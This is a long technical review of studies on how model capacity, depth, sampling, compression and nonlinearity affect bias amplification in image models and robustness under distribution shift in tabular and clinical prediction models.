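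Hall and colleagues used a number ε to set the strength of the bias, inverting positive images with probability ½ − ε and negative images with probability ½ + ε. If ε is 0.3, they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones, so 80% of the images with normal colours were positive. They averaged the results over 20 random divisions of the objects into two classes.

When ε is 0.3, 80% of the normal images are positive. A model that looks only at the colours would label every normal image positive, so its bias amplification would be 20 points, the highest possible. A model that ignores the colours and mislabels a random 10% of images would label 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the normal images positive, so its amplification would be −6 points. A negative score can therefore result from ordinary errors and does not show that a model has corrected a bias.

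In their main experiments, Hall and colleagues started from a residual network with 110 layers, 16 channels in its first layer and a weight decay of 0.0001. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so a higher value gives the network less capacity. They varied the depth from 8 to 110 layers, the width from 4 to 64 channels and the weight decay from 0.00001 to 0.01, changing one at a time.

In all three experiments, amplification was lowest at medium capacity and higher in both smaller and larger networks. Hall and colleagues report that networks with too little capacity can amplify bias even more than those with a lot. They suggest that a small network has to rely on features that are easy to extract, and inversion is easier to extract than an object's identity. A large network can extract both, and they suggest that using the group as well makes it more confident.

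The settings that maximized accuracy differed from those that minimized bias amplification. Accuracy kept rising with depth and width throughout the range, even where amplification was rising too. Accuracy was highest with a weight decay of 0.00019, while amplification was lowest with a weight decay of 0.00052. Tuning a model only for accuracy may therefore produce somewhat more amplification than necessary.

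If large networks amplify bias by becoming too confident, amplification should rise with overconfidence. Hall and colleagues measured overconfidence by comparing the networks' confidence with their accuracy. Amplification rose with overconfidence among high-capacity networks but fell as overconfidence rose among low-capacity ones, which fits the idea that amplification in low-capacity networks has a different cause.

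### How easy the group is to recognise

The result for small networks depends on the group being easier to recognise than the class. During training with ε at 0.3, the 110-layer network first became accurate on images that fitted the majority pattern and did badly on the rest, so amplification was high. Amplification then fell as the network learned to recognise the objects, and rose slightly near the end. When Hall and colleagues instead had the network predict whether an image was inverted, with the object determining the group, the network reduced the bias early in training.

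A more direct test used images that each blended two photographs, one showing the class and the other showing the group. The share of the blend that came from the group photograph was called η. When η was low, the networks' predictions were less biased than the data. Amplification began to increase once η passed 0.5, and at higher values the predictions became more biased than the data.

More training data also reduced amplification once the dataset was large enough. Amplification was low with very little data, probably because the networks overfitted and did not learn the link between group and class.

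These experiments are the best evidence on capacity and bias amplification, and they contradict the simple claim that amplification grows with complexity. But Hall and colleagues did not test a linear model, and even their 8-layer network was nonlinear. If the pattern extends to linear models, they would amplify bias strongly where a weighted sum of the inputs predicts the group better than the class, and reduce it where the sum predicts the class better. The study also covered only two groups and two classes of image.

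### Depth in image generators

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. If 10% of its training images show a 9 and the rest show a 6, about 10% of its output should be 9s. In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025) found that the share of 9s in the output fell as they made the network deeper.

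Hakemi and colleagues trained networks with two to six encoding blocks, the groups of layers that turn an image into an increasingly abstract representation. With two blocks, the generated digits almost matched the training data. Deeper networks produced fewer of the rarer digit, including when the training data had an 80–20, 70–30 or 60–40 split. To test whether the number of parameters was responsible, they enlarged the two-block network until it had almost as many parameters as the six-block one. Its results stayed close to those of the small two-block network.

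They found a similar pattern in 10,000 images from each of several networks trained on the celebrity photographs in CelebA.

| Network | Men in generated images | Difference from the training data (41.68% men) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 blocks | 40.33% | −1.35 points |
| 2 blocks, enlarged | 40.85% | −0.83 points |
| 3 blocks | 39.18% | −2.50 points |
| 4 blocks | 37.22% | −4.46 points |
| 5 blocks | 30.36% | −11.32 points |
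| 6 blocks | 28.85% | −12.83 points |

This experiment is the clearest evidence that depth itself can increase bias amplification. With 10,000 images, chance would typically shift the share of men by only about half a percentage point, so it cannot explain the results for the deepest networks. However, deeper networks have more nonlinear layers and more abstract representations, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

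Hakemi and colleagues think abstraction causes bias amplification. They compare a diffusion model to a method that classifies a new point by a vote among its nearest training examples. If 70% of the examples belong to one class and the classes are thoroughly mixed, a vote among three neighbours picks that class 78% of the time, and a vote among nine picks it 90% of the time. On their account, a deeper network averages over more training examples, which has the same effect. The effect disappears if the classes are far apart, because a point's neighbours then all belong to the same class.

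They also offer a proof, but one of its steps fails in a simple case. They picture generation as a ball rolling downhill on an "energy landscape" whose valleys are the images the model tends to produce, and they claim that abstraction makes the landscape smoother. They describe abstraction as a contraction, which moves points closer together, and each point keeps its energy when it moves. If the energy is x² and the contraction halves x, the new energy at z is (2z)² = 4z², which curves more sharply than x². The case for an effect of depth therefore depends on the experiments.

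Making a generator wider had the opposite effect in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a similar study that trained diffusion models on CelebA and on photographs of clothes. On CelebA, the large model changed the share of images with clear-cut attributes, such as eyeglasses or being male, by as little as 0.7 percentage points on average. A model with a quarter as many channels in its central layer produced much larger changes, although its images were only slightly worse. The study counted changes in either direction, so it measured how faithfully a model reproduces the data, not only whether it exaggerates the majority.

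They also found that measured changes can depend on the classifier that labels the generated images. For attributes that are matters of degree, such as "young" or "smiling", many faces lie close to the classifier's cut-off, so a slight change in the images moves many of them across it. The average change for such attributes in CelebA was at least 3.25 points. This problem is less serious for Hakemi and colleagues' results on gender, because few faces lie close to the cut-off for gender.

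### Sampling settings

The same trained network can reduce or amplify bias depending on how it generates images. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) changed only the settings of the sampler, the procedure that repeatedly applies the network to remove noise.

One setting is the guidance scale, w, which determines how strongly the sampler follows a request for a particular class. At each step, the network makes one prediction for the requested class and one without any request, and the sampler uses

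guided prediction = prediction with request + w × (prediction with request − prediction without request).

A higher guidance weight w makes images more typical of the class. Roos and colleagues tested this on digits whose background colour usually matched the digit, and on faces in which most young people were women and most old people were men. The generated images were less biased than the training data at low guidance with few steps, and more biased at high guidance.

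On the coloured digits, the number of steps also affected bias, but only when the sampler added fresh noise along the way. That sampler reduced bias with few steps and amplified it with many. Roos and colleagues suggest that most paths from noise to image lead to a typical example, so each random jump is more likely to land on such a path than to leave one.

Roos and colleagues saw a related pattern in Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model. When they asked it for "a portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of men varied from 94.9% to 98.7% depending on the number of steps. Image quality stopped improving well before the share of men stopped rising. They did not estimate the share of men among lawyers in the training data, so this shows that the bias changed, but not necessarily that the model amplified it.

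These results show that amplification depends on the whole generating procedure, so a comparison between two networks at one sampler setting may not hold at another. They do not account for the effect of depth, because Hakemi and colleagues' networks were not conditioned on class and so used no guidance.

### Captions and prompts

Some apparent amplification comes from comparing a model's output with the wrong part of its training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of people in 62 occupations and compared them with training images whose captions mentioned the same occupation. Their score for each occupation was

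|G − 50| − |T − 50|,

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training images. On average, the generated images were 12.57 points further from an even split.

But the prompts did not mention gender, while about 60% of the training captions did. Captions mention gender more often when the person's gender is unusual for the job. For mechanics, captions mentioned it for 68% of the training images showing women and 30% of those showing men. Suppose 25 of 100 such images show women. Removing the images whose captions mention gender leaves about 8 women and 52 or 53 men, so the share of women falls to 13%. A model that generates 13% women from a prompt without gender words would then match the training images whose captions also omit gender, even though it seems to have almost halved the share of women.

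Seshadri and colleagues made the training captions and the prompts more alike in several ways.

| Comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All training captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 points |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 points |

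The last figure is a lower limit because many of those captions specified the gender to draw. For captions without gender words, the amplification was 2.05 points. With both restrictions, two of the four prompts still showed statistically significant amplification, so mismatched captions explain most of the effect but perhaps not all of it.

Short prompts without gender words are a distribution shift from the detailed captions used in training, and that shift caused much of the apparent bias amplification. The study compared two versions of Stable Diffusion and found similar results, but it did not vary the model's size or depth, so it does not show whether a simpler generator would have done better.

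### Why linear models can amplify bias

Linear models can also amplify bias. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) shows this for logistic regression, using "bias" to mean that a model predicts one class more often than it occurs. When a dataset has many features that each only weakly predict the label, gradient descent gives them larger weights than the ideal classifier would. The size of the error depends on the amount of training data and the number of weak features. Removing the features with inflated weights reduced the bias without harming accuracy in both logistic regression and deep networks.

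In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) derived how model size affects ridge regression's error on each of two groups. Ridge regression fits a weighted sum of the inputs with a penalty on large weights. The two groups can differ in their true weights, the spread of their inputs and the amount of noise in their labels.

Their definition of amplification differs from the earlier ones, because it compares errors instead of predicted labels. They first train a separate model for each group and take the difference between the two errors. Then they train one shared model on everyone and take the difference between its errors on the two groups. The ratio is

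amplification = error gap of the shared model / error gap of the separate models.

A ratio above 1 means that sharing a model has widened the gap. If separate models have errors of 0.10 and 0.15, and the shared model has errors of 0.12 and 0.22, the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.10 and the ratio is 2.

One reason the gap can widen is that a shared linear model has to use the same weights for both groups. Take a single input whose variance is 2 in group 1 and 1 in group 2, and suppose its true weight is 1 in group 1 and 2 in group 2. If the groups are equally large and data are unlimited, separate models make no error. The shared weight is

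(2 × 1 + 1 × 2) / (2 + 1) = 4/3,

which gives an error of 2 × (1/3)² = 0.22 for group 1 and 1 × (2/3)² = 0.44 for group 2. The more variable group pulls the shared weight towards its own. The other group has twice the error, although neither group is a minority and there is no spurious correlation.

Errors in the weights can also affect the groups differently when their true weights are the same. Suppose a group's inputs are uncorrelated and each has variance a. If the model's weights differ from the true ones by a total squared amount D, the group's error is a × D. The gap between two groups is then

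|a₁ − a₂| × D,

so anything that makes the weights less accurate widens the gap.

To study model size, Subramonian and colleagues pass the inputs through a layer of m hidden units with fixed random weights and no activation function, and train only the weights that combine those units. The model is linear for any m, so they can change the number of parameters without changing nonlinearity.

The weights become especially inaccurate when the number of parameters is close to the number of training examples. The model then has barely enough parameters to fit every example, including the noise, and doing so usually requires very large weights. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, half from each group, and more input features than examples. Each separate model has only 5,000 examples, so the separate models' gap peaks at 5,000 parameters and the ratio drops below 1. The shared model's gap peaks at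 10,000 parameters, where the ratio rises above 1. Making a linear model larger can therefore reduce or increase amplification, depending on its size.

For models much larger than this, the theory predicts amplification whenever there are more input features than examples, with the greatest effect when the two numbers are similar. With three features for every four examples, models with more parameters than examples generally amplified the gap, and a weaker regularisation penalty increased the effect. Smaller models generally reduced the gap. A very strong penalty brought the ratio close to 1 for both larger and smaller models.

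The theory also covers a minority group with extra features that the majority lacks. Under some conditions, the minority's error stays higher than the majority's no matter how large the model is. Subramonian and colleagues connect this to Sagawa and colleagues' finding that overparameterisation can harm minority groups.

One experiment tested a prediction of the theory on a nonlinear network, using handwritten digits coloured red or green. Colour defined the group and had no relation to the digit, but 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones had the wrong label. When each colour had its own network, the two networks had very different errors because the green one learned from more wrong labels. As the theory predicted, sharing one network narrowed this gap. The shared network did about equally well on both colours, since it could learn from the red digits and apply the same rule to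 the green ones.

This test supports the theory in a case where bias falls, but not in the cases where large models amplify it. Subramonian and colleagues also note that random features often cannot learn even a single ReLU unit, so nonlinear networks may amplify bias in other ways. The theory does establish that model size can increase or decrease amplification while the model stays linear, so an effect of size in a deep network is not by itself evidence that nonlinearity has an effect.

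### Removing parameters from trained networks

Developers often compress a trained network to reduce the memory and computation it needs, by removing some of its weights (pruning) or storing each weight less precisely (quantization). Several studies of image networks found that compression harms disadvantaged groups more than others. If extra capacity were the main cause of bias, compression should help these groups.

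*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020) pruned networks trained on a two-class task with CelebA. Removing 95% of the weights reduced average accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%. In relative terms, the overall false-positive rate rose by 12.7%, while the rate for men rose by 49.5%. The absolute change for men was small, from 0.93% to about 1.4%, but average accuracy did not show how unevenly the false-positive rate had risen.

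*Prune Responsibly* (2020) found a similar pattern for classes rather than groups of people. As pruning removed more weights, performance fell most on rare or complex classes, even after the analysis accounted for differences in datasets, network types and pruning methods.

A likely reason is that a network needs some of its capacity for unusual examples. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) also cites 2022 work by Tran and colleagues that traced the disparities partly to how far each group lies from the decision boundary. Suppose pruning changes every score by up to 0.5. An example with a score of 3 keeps its label, but one with a score of 0.2 may not, so a group with many borderline cases loses more accuracy.

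*Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) examined networks with 80% to 99.5% of their weights removed. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) reviews this work and reports that moderate pruning need not increase bias, but that disparities for some protected attributes appear when very few weights remain. This resembles Hall and colleagues' finding that networks with too little capacity amplify bias strongly. The comparison is loose because most of these studies measured errors, not amplification, and a pruned network is still nonlinear. A small network trained from scratch might also behave differently from a large one that has lost most of its weights.

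Results for other kinds of model are less consistent. In one study of speech models, distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, increased gender bias but reduced age bias, while a form of pruning reduced bias. In language models, *Beyond Perplexity* (2024) found that compression barely changed the average score on a test of social bias, but scores for individual groups moved in both directions. With one quantization method, age bias rose by 9.4 points in a 13-billion-parameter model, while bias concerning combinations of race and gender fell by 1.2 points.

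## Linear models, trees and neural networks compared on tabular data

Tabular data have one row for each case and one column for each variable, like a bank's list of loan applicants. Linear models are more competitive on tabular data than on photographs, because a weighted sum of well-chosen columns often predicts nearly as well as a more complex model. The most accurate models are still usually ensembles of decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases into groups by thresholds, such as whether income exceeds £30,000, and gives every case in a group the same prediction. A random forest averages many trees. Gradient boosting, the method behind XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones. These ensembles are strongly nonlinear, since their predictions jump at each threshold and stay flat between thresholds. If nonlinearity made models brittle,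 these ensembles should lose more accuracy than logistic regression when the data change.

### A bank's changing customers

Hand argued that the coarse features of data outlast the fine ones, and he first examined how well a classifier can do with the coarse features. On ten randomly selected datasets, he compared linear discriminant analysis, one of the oldest linear classifiers, with the best result he could find in the literature. The linear method achieved between 85% and 100% of the best method's improvement over always choosing the most common class, so a more elaborate model has only a small advantage to lose under distribution shift.

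Hand then used a major UK bank's records of personal loans from 1993 to 1997 to see whether such a lead lasts. He trained a linear discriminant and a single decision tree on every second customer among the first 5,000. He tested both on the other 2,500 and on every second customer after that, up to the 60,000th. He measured misclassification, weighting errors on the rarer class (customers who defaulted) more heavily.

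The tree had the lower cost at first, but its lead had begun to fade by about the 40,000th customer. The loans ran for 24 months, so the bank would have had to wait two years to learn how its first 5,000 customers' loans turned out. By then it would have been considering roughly its 40,000th customer, so the tree's advantage would already have been shrinking when the bank could first use it.

The tree's performance fell by more than the linear model's, so its shift gap was larger, but Hand claimed only that the tree's advantage faded, not that the linear model overtook it. By the formula from Lin and colleagues, which is for squared error, even a tie would suggest that roughly half of the nonlinear detail still held. The test also involved only one bank and one tree, and a single tree is a much weaker method than the ensembles now in use.

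In *Comment*, a published reply, Friedman (2006) disputed Hand's reading of the ten datasets. On more than half of them, the linear method made at least 45% more errors than the best method. On one, its error rate was 8.3%, against 1.4% for the best method. Hand credited the linear method with 91% of the possible improvement over a baseline rule that was wrong 76% of the time, whereas Friedman counted nearly six times as many errors. He thought the ratio of errors mattered more in practice, since a postcode reader that makes twice as many errors costs the post office twice as much in misdirected mail.

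Friedman agreed that fitting the training data less closely guards against a changing population, but he saw no reason for this to favour older methods. Almost every modern method has a setting that controls its complexity, from a constant prediction to a very detailed one, so an analyst who expects the population to change can choose a simpler version. An older method fixes the degree of simplicity arbitrarily, and sometimes the result is not simple enough. For example, ordinary logistic regression fails completely when there are many more variables than cases.

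He also warned that analysts usually choose the amount of regularisation by testing on held-out data from the same period as the training data. Fitting details that are true now improves the score on such a test, whether or not they will last, so analysts end up with too little regularisation when the population is drifting.

Hand (2006), in *Rejoinder*, accepted the point about regularisation but replied that analysts often don't know how much they need. In that case, he saw no reason to expect a heavily regularised modern method to beat a simple old one. He also suggested that he and Friedman had different fields in mind, since Hand worked on credit scoring and fraud, where behaviour changes quickly, while Friedman cited science and engineering, where the underlying laws are more stable. Their exchange leaves a narrower claim than the one about brittleness, namely that a flexible model's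 lead on current data may overstate its lead on future data, especially if it was tuned only on current data.

### Noisy measurements

Measurement noise helps explain why the lead is often small to begin with, particularly in medicine. In the jointly normal case from Lin and colleagues, noise multiplies the degree-k component of a relationship by r^k, where r is the correlation between the true state and its measurement. The component's share of the outcome's variation is proportional to its square, so noise multiplies that share by r^(2k).

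Suppose that, with perfect measurement, a linear component would explain 30% of the variation in some outcome and a cubic component another 15%.

| Correlation between measurement and true state | Linear component explains | Cubic component explains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 15% |
| 0.7 | 14.7% | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 7.5% | 0.2% |

With a correlation of 0.7, a nonlinear model's maximum gain over a linear one falls from 15 percentage points to less than 2. Little of the nonlinear relationship that exists in the patients remains in the data. A nonlinear model also has to estimate it from a limited number of patients, and the estimation error can easily cancel the gain.

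The same arithmetic applies when measurement quality changes. If a new hospital's measurements have a correlation of 0.5 instead of 0.7, the cubic component keeps (0.5/0.7)³, or 36%, of its former size. That is below the threshold of one half, so the linear model becomes more accurate. If the correlation falls only to 0.6, the component keeps 63% and the nonlinear model remains more accurate. In both cases the models differ by only about half a percent of the outcome's variation. This kind of noise makes the choice between them matter less both before and after the shift.

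Errors in the labels work differently. If a proportion δ of each class carries the wrong label, Hand's formula for the apparent probability of a class amounts to

apparent probability = δ + (1 − 2δ) × true probability.

When δ is 5%, wrong labels shrink every difference between two patients' probabilities by a tenth, whether the difference comes from the linear or the nonlinear part of the relationship. Hand still recommended simpler models in this situation, because the terms that capture fine detail in a complicated model become very hard to estimate.

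### Accuracy on the worst-off group

The nonlinear models do better in larger comparisons. In *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) trained more than 340,000 configurations of 17 kinds of model on eight datasets. They divided the people in each dataset into four groups by two attributes, usually race and sex, and recorded the accuracy on the worst-off group. Tree ensembles trained in the standard way matched or beat neural networks trained with methods designed to protect such groups, including group distributionally robust optimization (DRO). On three of the four largest datasets, XGBoost was significantly better than the DRO methods, both overall and on the worst-off group.

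The study also included logistic regression, so it is one of the few direct tests of the claim on real data. The table compares the best worst-group accuracy of logistic regression with that of LightGBM, before and after tuning.

| Dataset and what it predicts | Rows | Logistic regression, tuned | LightGBM, default settings | LightGBM, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income (income) | 499,350 | 78.5% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
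| ACS Public Coverage (health insurance) | 341,487 | 71.8% | 73.8% | 74.5% |
| BRFSS (diabetes) | 175,745 | 84.9% | 83.4% | 87.0% |
| LARC (student grades) | 169,032 | 72.0% | 72.5% | 73.9% |
| Adult (income) | 48,845 | 80.8% | 83.4% | 83.7% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 7,215 | 64.4% | 66.7% | 71.8% |
| Communities and Crime (crime rate) | 1,994 | 75.4% | 65.8% | 83.6% |
| German Credit (credit risk) | 1,000 | 72.7% | 60.0% | 84.2% |

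Tuned LightGBM had higher worst-group accuracy than logistic regression on all eight datasets, by 1.3 to 11.5 percentage points. The gap between its best overall accuracy and its best worst-group accuracy was also smaller on every dataset, though only slightly on ACS Income. An ordinary neural network also had higher worst-group accuracy than logistic regression on all eight datasets, but by less than one percentage point on four of them.

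The comparison was slightly uneven because Gardner and colleagues tried 12,544 settings for LightGBM and only eight for logistic regression. The best of thousands of scores is partly luck, especially on a small dataset. German Credit had only 100 people in its test set, so one more correct prediction could raise a group's accuracy by several percentage points. Luck matters much less on the four largest datasets, where LightGBM led by 1.3 to 2.7 points.

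Using LightGBM's default settings removes this advantage, since nobody selected them for their score on these data. LightGBM with default settings still beat tuned logistic regression on five datasets, but it was about 10 and 13 points worse on the two smallest. A strongly nonlinear model can therefore do worse for minority groups when data are scarce and nobody has tuned it, though with hundreds of thousands of rows it usually did at least slightly better.

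Gardner and colleagues thought the trees' success probably followed from their high overall accuracy, but could not separate the effect of using trees from the effect of combining many models. Either way, the results contradict the idea that greater nonlinearity generally reduces accuracy for minority groups.

### Fifteen shifts in one benchmark

Those tests covered groups already present in the training data. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) tested models on groups or places missing from the training data. The benchmark has 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. In one, a model learns to predict hospital readmission using patients from some sources of admission and is then tested on patients from another. The paper compared 19 methods, including boosted trees, ordinary neural networks, networks designed for tables and training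 methods meant to improve robustness.

In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy were correlated across all tasks and models (0.81), much as they are for image models. No method consistently beat the boosted trees. Methods designed for robustness tended to have smaller gaps between the two accuracies, but only because their in-distribution accuracy was lower.

The next table gives accuracy before and after the shift for a boosted-tree model, an ordinary neural network and FT-Transformer, a more complex neural network for tabular data.

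| Task | CatBoost | Ordinary network | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 87.7% → 83.3% | 87.7% → 83.2% | 87.7% → 83.2% |
| Food stamps | 84.9% → 82.5% | 84.1% → 81.5% | 84.3% → 81.6% |
| College completion | 95.7% → 88.5% | 94.7% → 84.5% | 94.8% → 85.9% |
| Next answer correct | 94.3% → 58.4% | 93.3% → 58.3% | 93.9% → 59.2% |
| Childhood lead | 97.1% → 92.0% | 97.1% → 92.0% | 97.1% → 92.0% |
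| Loan repayment | 72.7% → 58.2% | 73.4% → 53.8% | 74.5% → 43.1% |

The differences between tasks are much larger than those between models. Much of the variation between tasks comes from label frequencies. In-distribution accuracy and the change in label frequency together explained more than 99% of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy.

A large shift gap on the childhood-lead and loan tasks can reflect a change in how common the outcome is, and need not mean that a model learned a fragile nonlinear rule. Elevated blood lead is so rare that always predicting "not elevated" would be right for nearly every child. The share of children with elevated lead differs by 5.1 percentage points between the two populations, which is exactly the shift gap of all three models. On the loan task, FT-Transformer lost 31.4 points, which also matches the change in label frequency, so a rule that ignored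 every input would have had the same gap.

TableShift cannot settle the question about linear models, because none of the 19 methods was linear. The correlation of 0.81 was also calculated across easy and hard tasks together, so some of it would appear even if models differed in robustness within each task. Gardner and colleagues accepted only tasks on which tuned baseline models had a clear shift gap, and when several data splits were plausible, they chose the one that hurt tree models most. If someone added logistic regression, its gap might look smaller partly because of this selection.

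Other benchmarks give similar results for trees and neural networks. According to the summary in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024), boosted trees outperformed other methods on WhyShift, a set of five datasets with shifts in time and place, but they still did worse on shifted data than on the original data. Helli and colleagues think the trees performed better than other methods probably because they fit the original data better. On Wild-Tab, a set of three large regression datasets, boosted trees had no advantage over ordinary neural networks.

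### Hospital models followed for years

Hospitals provide a more natural test, because a model can stay in use while patients, treatments and record-keeping change. Doctors need a model to rank patients correctly by risk (discrimination, usually measured by the AUC). They also need its predicted risks to match how often the outcome occurs (calibration), so that about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome. A model can lose calibration even when its discrimination holds steady.

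*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis, compared seven regression and machine-learning methods for predicting kidney injury during a hospital stay and death within 30 days of admission, using data from hospitals for US military veterans. All the models continued to rank patients well, but their calibration deteriorated. Contrary to the claim that more nonlinear models are more brittle, calibration deteriorated less in random forests and neural networks than in the regressions.

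*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* gives further details of the kidney study, which Davis and colleagues published in 2017. They trained the models on patients from 2003 and tracked the models' performance to 2012. The AUC stayed at around 0.75, but kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% of admissions, and all the models increasingly overestimated the risk. By then, a model that still predicted an average risk of 7.7% would have been about a quarter too high.

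The type of change affected which models drifted. The kidney models diverged when the relation between the predictors and the outcome changed. For mortality, random forests and neural networks were less sensitive to changes in the mix of patients, but so was a logistic regression with a penalty on the sum of its squared weights. Its drift was similar to the random forest's. Regularisation may therefore explain part of the apparent advantage of nonlinear models.

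A linear model may also lose calibration when the mix of patients changes. If risk rises along a curve, a straight line is too high for some patients and too low for others, and the errors balance out only for the mix in the training data. If a hospital begins to admit older patients, the errors no longer balance out. A model that has learned the curve still predicts the correct risk at each age.

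EuroSCORE is a linear score that predicts death after heart surgery from a weighted sum of risk factors, and its predictions drifted far from the actual death rate. In records of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland, it predicted an average risk of 5.6% in 2001, when 4.1% of patients died. In 2011 it predicted 7.6%, nearly three times the actual death rate of 2.8%.

### Contrary results on calibration

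Some studies found that logistic regression kept its calibration better than nonlinear models. Many of them report a calibration slope, b, from the equation

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × predicted log-odds.

Predictions are well calibrated when the slope is 1 and a = 0. If the slope is below 1, the predictions are too extreme, as happens when a model overfits. With a slope of 0.9 and a = 0, patients whose predicted risk is 90% have a real risk of about 88%. If the slope is above 1, the predictions are too cautious. With a slope of 1.4 and a = 0, a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to a real risk of about 96%, and a predicted risk of 10% to about 4%.

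*From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review of clinical prediction studies, describes a study of hospital readmission by Iwagami and colleagues. On data from later periods, logistic regression had calibration slopes of about 1, the ideal value, while boosted trees and random forests had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. Deep networks underestimated the risk of the patients most likely to return. This fits the claim that more nonlinear models are more brittle under distribution shift, although slopes of around 0.9 imply fairly small errors.

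Other results in the review rank the models differently. Lynam and colleagues found slopes close to 1 for gradient boosting (0.979) and a neural network (0.995), but 1.412 for a random forest. The review attributes the random forest's slope to overfitting, but a slope above 1 normally means that the predictions are not spread out enough, which is the opposite of overfitting. In Peng and colleagues' study of deaths among dialysis patients, logistic regression had a slope as high as 1.567.

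When a model is used at a new hospital, it can become worse at ranking patients by risk or lose calibration, depending on the kind of model. *Development of Electronic Health Record–Based Prediction Models for 30-Day Readmission Risk* tested models for heart-attack patients at an independent site. Random forest and gradient boosting had very poor calibration there, which the researchers took as a sign of overfitting, but ridge regression, a linear model, also had very poor calibration. The researchers preferred LASSO, a linear model whose penalty removes many of the variables, partly because of its calibration. However, LASSO ranked patients poorly at the new site, while random forest and gradient boosting lost less ranking ability. Whether LASSO was more robust than these two models therefore depends on whether a doctor needs good calibration or good ranking.

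*Predicting Mortality After Percutaneous Coronary Intervention in a Multiethnic Southeast Asian Population* found little difference between logistic regression and ensembles in predicting deaths after a procedure to open blocked heart arteries. Both kept calibration slopes close to 1 in a later group of patients, while single decision trees were less stable. Several models predicted slightly too many deaths, which is consistent with a fall in the death rate.

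*Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a systematic review, concludes that using few variables and recalibrating locally help a model work at new sites more than a complex architecture does. In one of its examples, a random forest with 20 variables worked moderately well at five Chinese hospitals and improved when researchers refitted it there.

Recalibration can be simple even for a complex model. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* recommends Platt scaling for small datasets. This method fits only two numbers, a slope and an intercept, to a model's existing scores, however many parameters the model has. But it leaves the ranking of patients unchanged, so it cannot repair a loss of discrimination.

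### Tabular foundation models

The newest competitors to boosted trees are tabular foundation models, of which TabPFN is the best known. Each is a transformer pretrained on a very large number of tables, many of them artificial. Given a whole training table and some new rows, it predicts the missing labels in a single pass without adjusting its parameters. These models are highly nonlinear and have far more parameters than a logistic regression, so they should be especially brittle if the claim is right.

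Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, tested seven models on nine tables with distribution shifts and ranked them on several measures of performance. The average ranks, where 1 is best, were:

| Model | Type | Average rank under shift |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 2.00 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 2.25 |
| TabPFN v2 | Foundation model | 4.25 |
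| RealMLP | Neural network | 4.25 |
| ModernNCA | Neural network | 4.25 |
| Random forest | Averaged trees | 5.00 |
| MLP | Ordinary neural network | 6.00 |

TabPFN v2 was further behind XGBoost under concept shift, where the relationship between inputs and label changes, than under covariate shift, where only the inputs change. A model that learns fine details of the original relationship would be expected to show this pattern, but XGBoost also learns such details and did better under both kinds of shift. The ranks are also based on accuracy after the shift, not on how much accuracy each model lost.

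Cheng and colleagues also tested what happens when more and more columns become unavailable, as when a sensor fails. The tree ensembles could be very brittle. On tasks that required predicting a number, CatBoost's typical error rose from 0.90 to 2.57 once all the columns were affected, while the ordinary network's rose only from 1.00 to 1.25 and TabPFN v2's from 0.93 to 1.32. On yes-or-no tasks with 60% of the columns affected, the ordinary network lost the least accuracy, 10.7 points, but CatBoost was slightly more accurate, at 71.4% against 69.8%. The order of the models depended on the kind of shift and the measure, and all of these models were nonlinear.

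Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine foundation models, including TabPFN v2 and several newer ones, on three TableShift tasks. AUC generally fell under distribution shift, with gaps of 0.003 to 0.060. The gaps were largest on the childhood-lead task, where the training and test households had different levels of poverty, and smallest on a voting task, where the test data came from the southern United States. Models with a higher AUC before the shift tended to have a higher one after it, and no model was consistently more robust than its AUC before the shift would suggest.

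AUC avoids the problem with the accuracy results on childhood lead, because a rule that gives everyone the same answer scores only 0.5. Loza and colleagues describe the loan task as a label shift, in which the share of positive cases changes but the cases within each class stay the same. Such a shift alone does not change a fixed model's AUC, so the drop on that task must come from some other difference between the borrowers.

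Neither study included a linear model, so they cannot show whether foundation models are more brittle than logistic regression. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) ran a wider test of two recent foundation models, TabPFN v2.5 and TabICL v2, on 14 datasets. Their accuracy losses ranged from negligible to catastrophic, which suggests that the dataset and the type of shift matter a great deal even for the same model.

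Models that look up similar past cases may have a weakness that other models don't. Many foundation models accept only a limited number of rows, so users may select the training rows that most resemble the new case. *TabDivER* (2026) notes that these rows may be out of date when relationships change over time. For example, a loan applicant may closely resemble someone from five years ago, when lenders and interest rates were different. Selecting a more varied set of rows helped TabPFN v2 on industrial datasets whose test data came later than the training data, but it could worsen the performance of models that have good selection methods of their own.

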